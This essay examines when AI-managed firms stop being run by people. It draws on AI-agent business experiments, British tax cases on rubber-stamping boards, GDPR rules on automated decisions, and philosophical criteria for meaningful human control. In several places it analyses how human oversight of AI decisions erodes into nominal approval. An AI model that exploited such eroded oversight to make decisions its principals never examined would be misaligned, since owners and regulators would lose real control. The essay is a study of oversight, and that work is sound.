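*Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test that Andon Labs published on 5 December, comes closer to having an AI run a company. Agents built on three leading AI models came up with their own business ideas and tried to make money from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a browser and email, and no human help.

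All fifteen businesses lost money. Together they made twelve sales and lost about $2,700 of their $15,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It sold nothing and spent little on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Seventy-seven hours is too short to tell whether any of them would have survived, and most human founders would also be losing money on their third day. The agents made the day-to-day decisions without people, but people chose the starting capital and closing time, banned cold outreach, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

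Skyfall AI announced in July 2026 that it would spend up to $1 million to buy a business and have an AI run it, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Skyfall wants a small online retailer or a firm selling software to other businesses, and that its AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support and finance. Co-founder Sam Pasupalak told Forbes, as quoted by Gizmodo, that Skyfall's confidence comes partly from an AI that ran a theme park in the video game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*. He hopes to automate businesses worth tens of millions, perhaps next year. By early December there was no news of a completed purchase.

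Buying a business with a trading history would make a better test than opening a gift shop, because Skyfall could compare results before and after the handover. UNLEASH (2026), a publication about human resources, objects that a business worth under $1 million has little organisation. Such a business has no middle managers to misunderstand a decision and no team that quietly stops following a policy, so success there would show little about running a company of several hundred people. It would also have few employees who could notice the AI's mistakes, as the baristas did.

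### Who would notice

Four questions help to sort these cases roughly: who sets the aim, who notices a failure, who may stop the operation, and who pays for the loss. The philosophical and legal criteria for human control are stricter.

| Business | Sets the aim | Notices a failure | May stop it | Pays for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, shop staff, customers | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
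| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Baristas | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Fifteen online businesses | Andon Labs | The agents, without human help | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Distributor, stage 4 | The family and its managers | The AI system, then customers | The family, if it can replace the system | The family |

Only the column on noticing failures varies much. People set the aim, can stop the operation and pay for the loss in every row, including the distributor's fourth stage, where managers no longer approve individual orders. Those three conditions are enough to show that "AI-run" overstates what has happened at Andon Market, but not that a firm is human-run, because nearly every business with a human owner meets them.

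The aim, "make a profit", is also weak evidence because it left Luna free to choose nearly everything about the shop. It wasn't quite the founders' real aim either, since they expected a loss and wanted to learn how an AI manager behaves. They can treat the rent as a research cost. An ordinary shopkeeper with the same accounts would have to change the manager or close, so Andon Market's survival shows little about whether an AI-managed shop could compete.

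Noticing problems matters most because the other powers depend on it. Andon Labs could have ended the contract of the employee who kept arriving late at any time, but it left the matter to Luna for months and stepped in only after the employee had been late for most shifts. It was also watching more closely than most owners would, because its business is observing experiments like this one. In September the company began letting outsiders on a waiting list hand their own businesses to agents through Pion, the platform it built for these experiments. It acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and wants strong automatic monitoring in place first.

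The family members who own the distributor sell bicycle parts and have no such reason to watch their AI system. If it lost track of a discount a salesperson had promised a repair shop in Galway, the shop would notice first, and the family would find out only if a person at the distributor still answered the phone.

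## How courts decide who really made a company's decisions

Since at least 1906, British judges have distinguished boards that make decisions from boards that only sign them, because the difference can determine where a company pays tax. A company registered abroad may owe British corporation tax if its "central management and control" is in Britain. To avoid that tax, someone living in London might register a company in Jersey or Bermuda, appoint directors there and keep making the decisions at home. When the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspects this, a tribunal has to work out whether the directors made the decisions they signed. None of these disputes involved AI, but they show what evidence persuades judges that people with full legal power to make a company's decisions did not make them.

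### Where the real business is

The rule goes back to *De Beers v Howe* (1906), which Lord Justice Newey recounts in the Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020). The diamond company De Beers had its head office and mines in South Africa and held its general meetings there. But most of its directors lived in England, and the board settled the diamond sales contracts, the development of the mines and the use of the profits at meetings in London. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a company resides where it carries on its real business, which is where its central management and control "actually abides". Lord Loreburn called this a question of fact, which judges should settle by studying how the business runs instead of reading its rules.

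The directors at Kimberley could spend a limited sum, and the mines managed their own wages and materials. The Lords still placed the company's centre in London, because they were looking for the people who made its highest decisions. The distributor's purchasing manager could likewise hand over every order for inner tubes without changing who makes the distributor's highest decisions.

*Unit Construction v Bullock*, reported in 1960, concerned three Kenyan companies whose constitutions placed their management in Kenya. Their directors stood aside, and the parent company's board in London made all the important decisions and many of the minor ones. The Lords held that the companies were resident in Britain because they were actually managed there, even though the London board had no right to run them in this way. On this reasoning, the distributor's directors are not necessarily running it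 just because Irish law gives them the job.

### Influence and dictation

Most parent companies tell their subsidiaries what they want, and most subsidiaries do it. If that were enough to give the parent control, few subsidiaries would have a tax residence independent of their parent's. The Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Wood v Holden* (2006). Price Waterhouse, an accountancy firm, had designed a tax plan in which a Dutch company, Eulalia, bought shares in a card-shop business for £23.7 million and sold them three months later for nearly £30.8 million. The bank ABN AMRO, Eulalia's managing director, signed the papers Price Waterhouse had prepared.

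Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished two ways an outsider can take control of a company. The outsider can bypass the board, as the London parent did in *Unit Construction*, or dictate the board's decisions. Proposing, advising and influencing are not enough. Price Waterhouse had expected ABN AMRO to agree, but nobody had told the bank what to decide, so the bank made Eulalia's decisions and the company was resident in the Netherlands.

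Chadwick added that a decision remains a decision even if the directors took it without proper information or in breach of their duties. Mr Justice Park, who had heard an earlier appeal in the case, thought it would be different if directors signed "mindlessly", without even thinking what the documents were. Aghion and Tirole would probably say that Price Waterhouse had much of the real authority over Eulalia's two transactions, but for tax purposes it was enough that the bank knew what it was signing and could have refused.

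A tribunal clarified what this standard requires in *Laerstate v HMRC* (2009), which concerned a Dutch company owned by the businessman Dieter Bock. It held that directors who follow an owner's wishes are still making the decisions as long as they have the minimum information anybody would need to decide whether to follow them. It found that Laerstate did not meet this requirement and was resident in Britain.

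Tax Journal's *Development Securities and company residency* arranges the possibilities on a scale:

1. The directors sign without thinking about what they are signing.
2. They know what they are signing, but do not consider it or lack the minimum information to decide.
3. They consider the outsider's wishes with that minimum, though a reasonable director would want more.
4. They make an informed decision.

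Only the first two steps count as rubber-stamping. If the AI system stands in for the outsider, the distributor's purchasing manager is at step 4 in the second stage, when she studies each order and rings the supplier about odd ones. In the third stage, she may well be at step 3 if she reads all two hundred lines and thinks about them, because "nine days of stock left, usual factory, usual price" could be the minimum information she needs. If she opens six items and presses the button, she is at step 2 for the other 194, or at step 1 if she never looked at the list.

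### Checking everything except the merits

In *Development Securities*, a British property group set up three companies in Jersey in 2004 to buy assets from it for more than they were worth, so that the group could claim larger tax losses. The plan worked only if the companies were resident in Jersey when they bought the assets. The companies' directors examined the purchases in detail. Their first board meeting ran from about eleven until four, with a break for lunch. They took legal advice in both Britain and Jersey, and they read the contracts closely enough to notice a discrepancy in a notice period.

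The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax disputes first, nevertheless found that the parent in London had made the decision. The meeting notes recorded no discussion of whether the purchases were a good idea for the Jersey companies or the group, but they did record that the board would sign "upon receipt of instruction" from the parent. The tribunal gave almost no weight to the statement in the minutes that the directors had agreed "after consideration". It thought the directors had checked that the plan was legal and then administered somebody else's decision.

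The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in *Development Securities v HMRC* (2019), but the Court of Appeal restored it in 2020 because the Upper Tribunal had misread the first tribunal's reasons. The Court of Appeal did not settle whether those reasons were right. Collyer Bristow's *Corporate residence of subsidiaries* (2021), a law firm's note on the case, describes how two of the three appeal judges disagreed. Lord Justice Nugee thought the only question about the directors was "did they make the decision?" In his view, directors who meet, understand a proposal and agree to it have made the decision, and a parent company's instruction only explains why they made it. Lord Justice David Richards saw nothing wrong with the first tribunal's reasoning that if the directors were just acting on an instruction, the parent had made the decision.

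The same disagreement would arise over a manager who checks every order from the AI system for arithmetic, legality and a valid supplier, but never asks whether the firm should buy the goods. On Nugee's view, she makes a decision each time she approves an order, and her reason is that the system proposed it. On Richards's view, she might only be checking a decision she did not make. If errors were planted to test her, she would catch many of them, because she looks for mistakes like wrong quantities and missing prices. A high catch rate would therefore not show which judge's view fits her better.

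Australia's highest court leans towards Richards. In *Bywater Investments* (2016), a man claimed to own and run several companies from abroad, but the trial judge found that his role was "fake" and that a Mr Gould controlled them from Sydney. The High Court upheld that finding. Four of its judges wrote that a board is not in control if it mechanically carries out an outsider's directions. They asked why an outsider who makes the decisions should count as usurping the board's role when the board doesn't meet, but not when it meets only to pretend to make them.

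### Twenty thousand pages about one company

*Cogefin (Bermuda) Ltd v HMRC*, which the First-tier Tribunal decided on 30 July 2026, is the most detailed recent case. Cogefin was registered in Bermuda in 1996 and held investments for a family trust. Its directors were lawyers in Bermuda. Giuseppe Ciardi, an investment banker living in Britain, had provided the trust's wealth and was its beneficiary. He was not a director and described himself as the company's investment adviser, according to Deloitte's *Business Tax Briefing* (2026).

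HMRC argued that the directors approved what Ciardi had already decided. Cogefin and Ciardi replied that the directors had considered his recommendations and made their own decisions, as Solicitor News' *Bermuda Company ruled UK tax resident* reports. A signed resolution is consistent with either account, so the tribunal examined the company's correspondence. It ran to 20,148 pages over two decades, according to *Location, location, location* by the accountancy firm S&W. The tribunal trusted these papers more than the witnesses, who it thought were honest but tended to describe what should have happened.

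Several habits in the papers counted against the directors:

- Ciardi settled deals before the board saw them. He negotiated a £2 million purchase of shares in Lavendon Group directly with the bank Morgan Stanley, and the directors received a request for the authorising documents only afterwards.
- Banks took their instructions from him, and the directors' signatures followed.
- The directors signed the company's accounts without reviewing them.
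- The administrators asked him to approve invoices, payments and calls for money that Cogefin had already promised to investment funds.

The last habit, asking permission to pay bills the company legally owed, may be the most revealing. A company has to pay such bills, so there is no advice to ask for, and people who request permission must think that somebody else is in charge. Devereux Chambers' *FTT Releases Decision on Corporate Residence* adds that Ciardi even made decisions about paying property taxes, and that the directors saw themselves as trustees and treated his messages as instructions from the trust's true owner. Barristers from Devereux Chambers represented HMRC, but firms that were not involved describe the findings in much the same way.

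According to Saffery's *Corporate tax update* (2026), the tribunal found that the directors gave Ciardi's proposals a "sense check" at most. Deloitte reports that the "very few instances" in which they made their own decisions were not enough to make Cogefin resident in Bermuda as well as Britain. The tribunal concluded that Ciardi had exercised central management and control throughout, and that Cogefin was resident in Britain from 1999 to 2017.

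The tribunal also found that nobody had acted deliberately. The directors sincerely believed that Cogefin was not resident in Britain, so it treated the failure to tell HMRC as careless and cut the penalties to 25% of the tax at stake. The directors had approved another person's decisions for nineteen years without seeing a problem. A manager who tells her board that she still makes the purchasing decisions may be just as sincere, and the board would learn more from her records than from her answer.

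A First-tier decision does not bind other tribunals, and *Cogefin* depended on its own facts. The kinds of evidence used in the case can still serve as a checklist for a company where an AI system has Ciardi's role.

| Evidence in *Cogefin* | Distributor, stage 2 | Distributor, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms settled before the approvers saw them | No, the manager can still change the order | Yes, if the system has already agreed prices with factories |
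| Outsiders took instructions from the adviser | No, staff place the orders | Yes, factories deal with the system |
| Approvers signed without reading | No | Yes, for 194 items in 200 |
| Approvers asked permission for what was theirs to decide | Unlikely | Possible, if a manager checks with the system before granting a small discount |
| Few decisions began with the approvers | No, the manager regularly changes proposals | Yes, apart from any changes to the six items opened |

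On this evidence, the purchasing manager decides in the second stage but no longer decides most orders in the third. The six items she opens would not be enough to change that, just as the directors' occasional decisions were not enough for Cogefin. The sharpest change is in the second row, where a factory with a question about an order writes to the software instead of the manager, which shows that people outside the firm have formed their own view of who is in charge.

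A tribunal would also have better records than in *Cogefin*, since the distributor's software can log which items the manager opened and for how long. But the software can produce misleading records just as easily. If an AI system wrote a paragraph of reasons for each approval, the firm would have thousands of pages of careful reasoning that nobody there had done. Collyer Bristow advises foreign boards to record why they agreed to a proposal, and warns against letting advisers draft the minutes beforehand. Reasons written for the approver by the system that made the proposal have the same defect as minutes drafted in advance.

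### Decisions about one person

The tax cases concern how a company was run over months or years, whereas European data protection law has a test for single decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When the firm relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can insist that a human step in and can contest the result.

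Whether the rule applies then depends on the word "solely". In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that firms cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee click a button after each decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, would have had the authority to change decisions but not the time to consider that information.

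In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case about drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said a team of its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges did not, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was more than symbolic. They ordered Uber to tell drivers more about how it had made the decisions. A firm that automates such decisions would therefore be wise to keep evidence of what its reviewers did, since saying that it had reviewers may not be enough.

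The EU's Court of Justice considered an earlier step in the process in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt, and a lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might be unable to get an explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to.

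This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The lender had formal authority, but the judges looked at what determined the outcome in practice. They found it enough that the lender nearly always followed SCHUFA's score, whereas a judge applying *Wood v Holden* would have required SCHUFA to have told the lender what to do.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person. Ministers can also make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful. The provisions, in force since February 2026, also relaxed the rule on solely automated decisions. Firms may now make most of them as long as they inform the person, listen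 to objections and provide a human review on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. The European Commission also proposed a looser rule in November 2025, which would let firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

The distributor is in Ireland, so the European rule applies when its AI system rejects somebody for a warehouse job. In the second stage, a manager who reads the application and can overrule the system is probably involved enough. In the third, the manager approves a shortlist in Monday's batch, and the rejected applicants may not appear on the screen. The distributor would then have trouble distinguishing its case from Uber's. If it bought the applicants' scores from an outside company and nearly always followed them, that company might be making the decisions too.

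Data protection law therefore demands more of an approver than tax law does. An ill-informed director still makes the decision for tax purposes, but an ill-informed reviewer may not count as involved under the GDPR. The tax rule exists to locate a company, and any genuine decision by its board can do that. The GDPR rule exists to protect the person affected by a decision, who gains nothing from a reviewer who knows nothing. Someone who wants to know whether people run a firm in more than name has reason to prefer the stricter GDPR standard, but it covers only decisions about individuals, so no one can use it to challenge an order for inner tubes or the choice of a factory.

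### A tool or another decision-maker

Company law distinguishes between delegating a task and abdicating responsibility for it. An English judge set out the standard when disqualifying several former directors of Barings, a London bank that collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid enormous losses in Singapore. Directors may delegate work and trust the people who do it, but they must know and understand the business well enough to do their own job, and they must keep supervising. By that standard, the distributor's board could let an AI system place orders as long as some director understood how it worked, what it had been buying and when to stop it. A board that signed the software contract and never checked on the system again would have abdicated, but it would still be liable, because directors cannot escape their duties by neglecting them.

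A court can use that rule to decide whom to blame, and it works equally well whether the board gave the work to a person or a program. The central management cases are harder to apply to AI. Each time judges concluded that a board had not decided, they could name somebody who had, such as the parent's board in London, Gould in Sydney or Ciardi. In *Wood v Holden*, Chadwick defined an outsider as a *person* who takes no part in the formal process, but there may be no such person if the distributor's managers have stopped deciding.

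Viscount Simonds faced this possibility in *Unit Construction*. If he ignored the London board because it had no right to manage the Kenyan companies, he wrote, he would be left with a company "without any central management at all". He treated this as a reason to accept that the London board was in charge. A tribunal looking at a firm in the distributor's fourth stage would have no equivalent of the London board to identify as in charge.

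The tribunal could look for a person behind the software. The supplier may have limited what the system recommends, but a supplier with thousands of customers hardly decides how many inner tubes one of them buys. A better candidate is whoever at the distributor writes the system's instructions. If that person tells it which factories to prefer, how much stock to hold and when to discount, the tribunal could reasonably find that a person still controls purchasing. That finding would be harder to support if the instructions amount to "keep costs down".

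More probably, a tribunal would treat the AI system as a tool, like a spreadsheet, and the use of it as the board's own decision. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Nugee's view of *Development Securities* supports the same conclusion, because a board that chooses to follow all of the software's recommendations is still making a decision.

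This protects customers, since a firm cannot blame its software. But it has a serious weakness as an account of who runs the firm, which we can see by changing one fact in *Cogefin*. Suppose Ciardi had been an AI system that the directors subscribed to, with everything else the same. The system agrees the Lavendon purchase with Morgan Stanley, the banks follow its instructions, the directors sign accounts they haven't read, and the administrators ask it whether to pay the property tax. The 20,148 pages would show the same conduct by the directors. But a tribunal that regarded the system as the board's tool would probably find that the board had exercised control in Bermuda, and the company would escape British tax.

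In *Cogefin*, the judges found that the directors did not decide and that Ciardi did. The evidence for the first finding would be just as strong if Ciardi had been a program. The judges needed the second finding because tax law has to assign a company a location. Someone asking whether people run the distributor doesn't need to identify who or what runs it instead. It is enough to learn that the managers treated proposals as instructions and signed what they had not read. The philosophical criteria for human control also concern the link between people and an outcome, so people can lack control even if it has not passed to anyone else.

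Defenders of ordinary delegation can point out that subscribing to the system was a real decision, which the directors could reverse by cancelling. A subsidiary's board, by contrast, cannot dismiss its parent company. Ciardi's power over the directors came partly from their belief that the money was really his. The distributor's managers have no such reason to defer to their AI system, so their control depends on whether they would notice when they should cancel and could run purchasing without the system.

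Even with a careful board, many of the firm's decisions would fall under neither body of law. If the family's directors debated the yearly budget for a whole day, with rival proposals and independent figures, a tribunal would easily find that they exercised central management and control. A rejected applicant could demand that a person look at the application. But the firm also makes perhaps a hundred thousand decisions a year about orders and prices, and the family could lose control of all of them without giving anybody grounds to go to court.

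## Criteria for meaningful human control of a firm

Few of a firm's orders and prices reach a court, so judging whether people still control them requires another test. Philosophers developed one for weapons that choose their own targets. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it still has no universally accepted definition. The idea behind the phrase was that a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not control the weapon.

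*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, and began applying them to self-driving cars as well as weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of medical AI, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential, though 17 of the works it covered mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking. A firm is harder to assess than a car because it makes many kinds of decisions for people who want different things.

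### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the debate about free will for their account of meaningful human control. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A woman with a severe fear of going outdoors may see someone collapse in the street, accept that she should help, and still be unable to leave the house. Her behaviour doesn't respond to her reasons, so she doesn't control it in this sense.

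A machine meets the tracking condition when its behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature of the room and is unaffected by the humidity. A system can appear to track one thing while tracking another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

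The distributor could be misled in the same way. Suppose the family wants to keep buying from a factory it has trusted for thirty years, and the AI system does so. If the system picked the factory only because it was the cheapest last year, it will switch as soon as a cheaper one appears, and the family could not tell this from last year's orders. It could find out by replaying those orders with a higher price for that factory and checking whether the system still buys there.

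Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. All of them act in good faith, but none meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control. The same could happen at the distributor if the supplier's engineers know that the software orders badly whenever a factory changes its product codes, while the purchasing manager accepts that orders are her job but has never heard of the problem.

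Being able to trace an outcome to a responsible person isn't enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that if you knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you cannot blame the coin. The outcome traces back to you because you understood the method and have to answer for the result, but the coin would have landed the same way whatever your reasons were. Similarly, a manager who knows that her AI system is unreliable and signs everything anyway deserves the blame for a bad order, even though she did not control it.

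### Whose reasons count in a firm

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system should follow people's reasons, but they don't specify whose. The people might be operators, designers or legislators, and their aims might be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon does what the commander wants, it is under meaningful human control.

This openness causes trouble in a firm. Suppose the distributor's AI system has to decide whether to deliver on Saturdays. Repair shops want the deliveries, warehouse staff want their weekends off, the sales manager wants to please the shops, and the family wants whichever option is more profitable. The system can't follow all of their reasons. If following anyone's reasons were enough, it could follow only those of its supplier, who may have restricted what it recommends, and the distributor would count as human-run although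 nobody who works there or owns it had any influence.

A better rule for firms is that the reasons that matter are those of the people whom the firm's own arrangements put in charge of a decision. These are the purchasing manager for orders, the managing director and the board for the budget, and the family for selling the company. The interests of staff and customers matter as things these people ought to consider. A firm that ignored its staff's interest in having weekends off could be a bad employer and still be run entirely by people.

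### Small decisions that add up

Work on agents has made tracking more demanding. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates the reasons closest to an action from more remote ones, such as plans and commitments. In its invented example, an AI secretary answers messages and declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense, perhaps because the time is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals over a week go to them. She regards supervising students as one of her main duties and would have objected to the pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

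A distributor might buy each batch of inner tubes from whichever factory can deliver soonest, and find after a few years that one factory supplies nearly all of them. Nobody decided to depend on that factory, and reviewing individual orders more carefully would not have helped much, because each order was sensible.

Baum and colleagues propose that people write an agenda before the agent starts work. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. People then inspect the agent's actions as a whole and revise the agenda. The distributor's agenda might limit any factory to half of a product line and require the system to ask before dropping an old supplier. With such an agenda and regular inspections, the managers could have more control at stage 4 than at stage 3, although they would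 approve nothing in advance.

Good managers already delegate to people in this way. Baum and colleagues cite the management writer Peter Drucker, who advised setting goals and constraints beforehand and assessing the results afterwards. They argue that a human subordinate also picks up unwritten commitments through training and conversation, but an AI agent may not, so people have to write more down. The difference may be smaller than they suggest. An agent that has read twenty years of the distributor's emails could know the family's habits better than a buyer who joined last spring, and a buyer can also appear to agree in a meeting without changing what they do.

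Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the problem that reasons often fail to pick out a best option, which a better agenda cannot fully solve. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they aren't equal, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not settle the choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks people shape who they are by committing to an option in such cases.

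Two applicants for a job at the distributor can be like this, one with long experience and the other quick to learn. An AI system that chose between them could respond properly to every reason, and nobody could call its choice wrong. Yet a few dozen such choices decide what sort of people work there. If Chang is right, a firm can meet the tracking condition and still leave many of the choices that form its character to software. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research. The managers could ask the system to refer close calls about staff and suppliers to them, but they would then rely on it to recognise those calls.

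### Five simpler criteria

Owners and regulators may prefer criteria that they can check without a theory of reasons. The weakest is that people set the aims. Liu and Xu require this, together with a human final say over crucial choices. By itself, the criterion is easy to meet, as it was for the gift shop in San Francisco. It is more demanding if the aims rule something out, as "never buy from a factory that has failed a safety audit" does.

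Another possible criterion is that people understand the firm's main decisions. Ordinary companies would fail this test if it applied to each person separately, since the chief executive of a drug company approves trials without following all the chemistry. But someone at the company does follow it, and the chief executive can ask them, so the criterion should apply to the firm's people taken together. Kozlovski discusses an invented human resources executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, because accredited software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women, which Herbert has no reason to suspect. He can explain why he trusted the software but not why it recommended rejecting April. If nobody else at the company can explain that either, its people don't understand its hiring, even if several of them approved the rejection.

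The useful test of human control is whether a manager would have found out if there had been a good reason to reject an order. It is not enough that the outcome would have been different if her judgement had been different. A manager with a veto meets that condition even if she never opens an order, because she would have rejected it if she had thought it was a mistake. Her catch rate on planted errors is evidence of whether she would have found out, but merely having the right to veto is not.

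A further criterion is that people can refuse a proposal without serious harm to the firm. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) says of research laboratories that a person's approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks, and actually override a recommendation or refer it to someone else. A harmful refusal is a sign of lost control only when the harm comes from the AI system's own conduct, for example because it submitted an order for approval with only a week of stock left. Firms run by people often face harmful refusals for other reasons. If only one factory in the world makes a certain valve, a distributor can't refuse its price, but that doesn't mean the factory runs the distributor.

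The last candidate criterion is that people can dismiss the AI. Boards rely on being able to dismiss chief executives, so this power matters. But if the family replaces one AI system with another, the managers make no more of the purchasing decisions than before. The family would influence results roughly as voters do when they change a government. It would have more control if its people could take back the work.

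### A measure of the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer tried to replace such judgements with a number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A yes-or-no outcome that happens with probability p has an entropy of

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

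This is 0 if we can always predict the outcome and 1 bit if it is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. If Z is what finally happens and Y is what the machine produced, then

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome after we learn what the machine produced. If the machine's output always settles the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If the outcome has nothing to do with the machine's output, the share is 1.

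Suppose the distributor's AI system recommends reordering 200 of 400 items each week. The purchasing manager rejects 20 of those recommendations and orders 20 items that the system left out. The distributor still reorders half of the 400 items, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation for an item, there is a 10% chance that the manager did the opposite, which leaves −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her share is 47%.

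| Recommended items she rejects, out of 200 | Other items she orders, out of 200 | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 47% |
| 6 | 6 | 19% |
| 2 | 2 | 8% |
| 2 | 0 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last rows resemble stage 3, where the manager sees only the items that the system proposes.

In Douer and Meyer's main example, a person and a weapon's software both try to tell targets from other objects. If the same preferences about errors apply to both, the human share falls below 20% once the software is more than twice as good at this as the person, and close to zero once it is more than three times as good. In the model, the share is the same whether the person has to authorise each attack or only has the chance to stop it. By this measure, a distributor that replaced its approval button with a right to cancel orders would leave the human share unchanged.

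In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with a computer's help. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people contributed and how much they felt they had contributed. However, people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, so they contributed a larger share than they should have.

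The measure has drawbacks as a criterion for firms. Like the override rate, it does not distinguish a manager who reverses recommendations at random from one who studies every item. The person's share also rises when the person and the machine have different aims. With software three times as good as the person, the share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for acting differed more than tenfold, so the distributor could increase its manager's share by buying a system with the wrong aims. The formula also attributes to the machine everything that reaches the outcome through it, including the instructions the manager wrote.

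Douer and Meyer also assume that the pattern of decisions is stable, which is doubtful while a manager gradually stops reading. They suggest recalculating the share at intervals. Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* has since developed a version for decisions that change over time. A falling share would give the family a reason to investigate but, like a falling override rate, would not show the cause.

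### The criteria on hard cases

The following cases separate the criteria:

- An owner lives abroad and reads one report a year, while a human chief executive makes every decision.
- A manager studies every proposal from an AI system that suits her so well that she never disagrees.
- A trading fund's staff write exact rules for buying and selling, and computers carry out thousands of trades a day that no person sees.
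- A manager often changes small orders but accepts every large one unread.
- The distributor is at stage 3 or stage 4.

In every case, people set the aims and can dismiss whoever or whatever makes the decisions, so those two criteria do not distinguish the cases. The other criteria give these results.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing | People understand the decisions | Their judgement affects outcomes | Refusal at bearable cost | Human share |
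|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absentee owner, counting only the owner | Weak | No | No | Hardly | No | Zero |
| The same firm, counting the chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Perfectly matched AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zero |
| Trading fund | Yes | Yes | The rules, not each trade | Through the rules | By stopping the machines | Zero |
| Trivial overrides | Doubtful on large orders | Doubtful | Small orders | Small orders | Yes | Possibly high |
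| Stage 3 | Depends on instructions | Doubtful | Six items in 200 | Six items in 200 | Yes, if she notices | Near zero |
| Stage 4 | Depends on instructions | Depends on inspection | Depends on inspection | Through instructions | Mostly after the event | Zero |

The owner who lives abroad meets almost none of the criteria, yet people run the company, because the chief executive is a person. Criteria that cover only owners would therefore wrongly exclude a very common kind of firm run by people. The family at stage 4 may know as little about its firm as this owner does, but no other person decides most of the firm's orders.

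The information measure fails most clearly when the AI is perfectly matched to the manager. She would have stopped a bad proposal but never received one, so her share is zero although she gave up nothing. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, she can be fully in control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that this account bases control mainly on whether the system's behaviour follows the reasons of the people in charge, and much less on how often they intervene.

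The manager and the system can also agree because she is following it, as when she has read its proposals for five years and now wants whatever it recommends. To test whether the proposals respond to what she wants, the family could ask her to plan next season's buying before she sees the system's plan, give her plan to the system as an instruction, and check whether the orders change. If her plan always matches the system's, the test is inconclusive, and only somebody who has not worked with the system could say whether she would once have planned differently.

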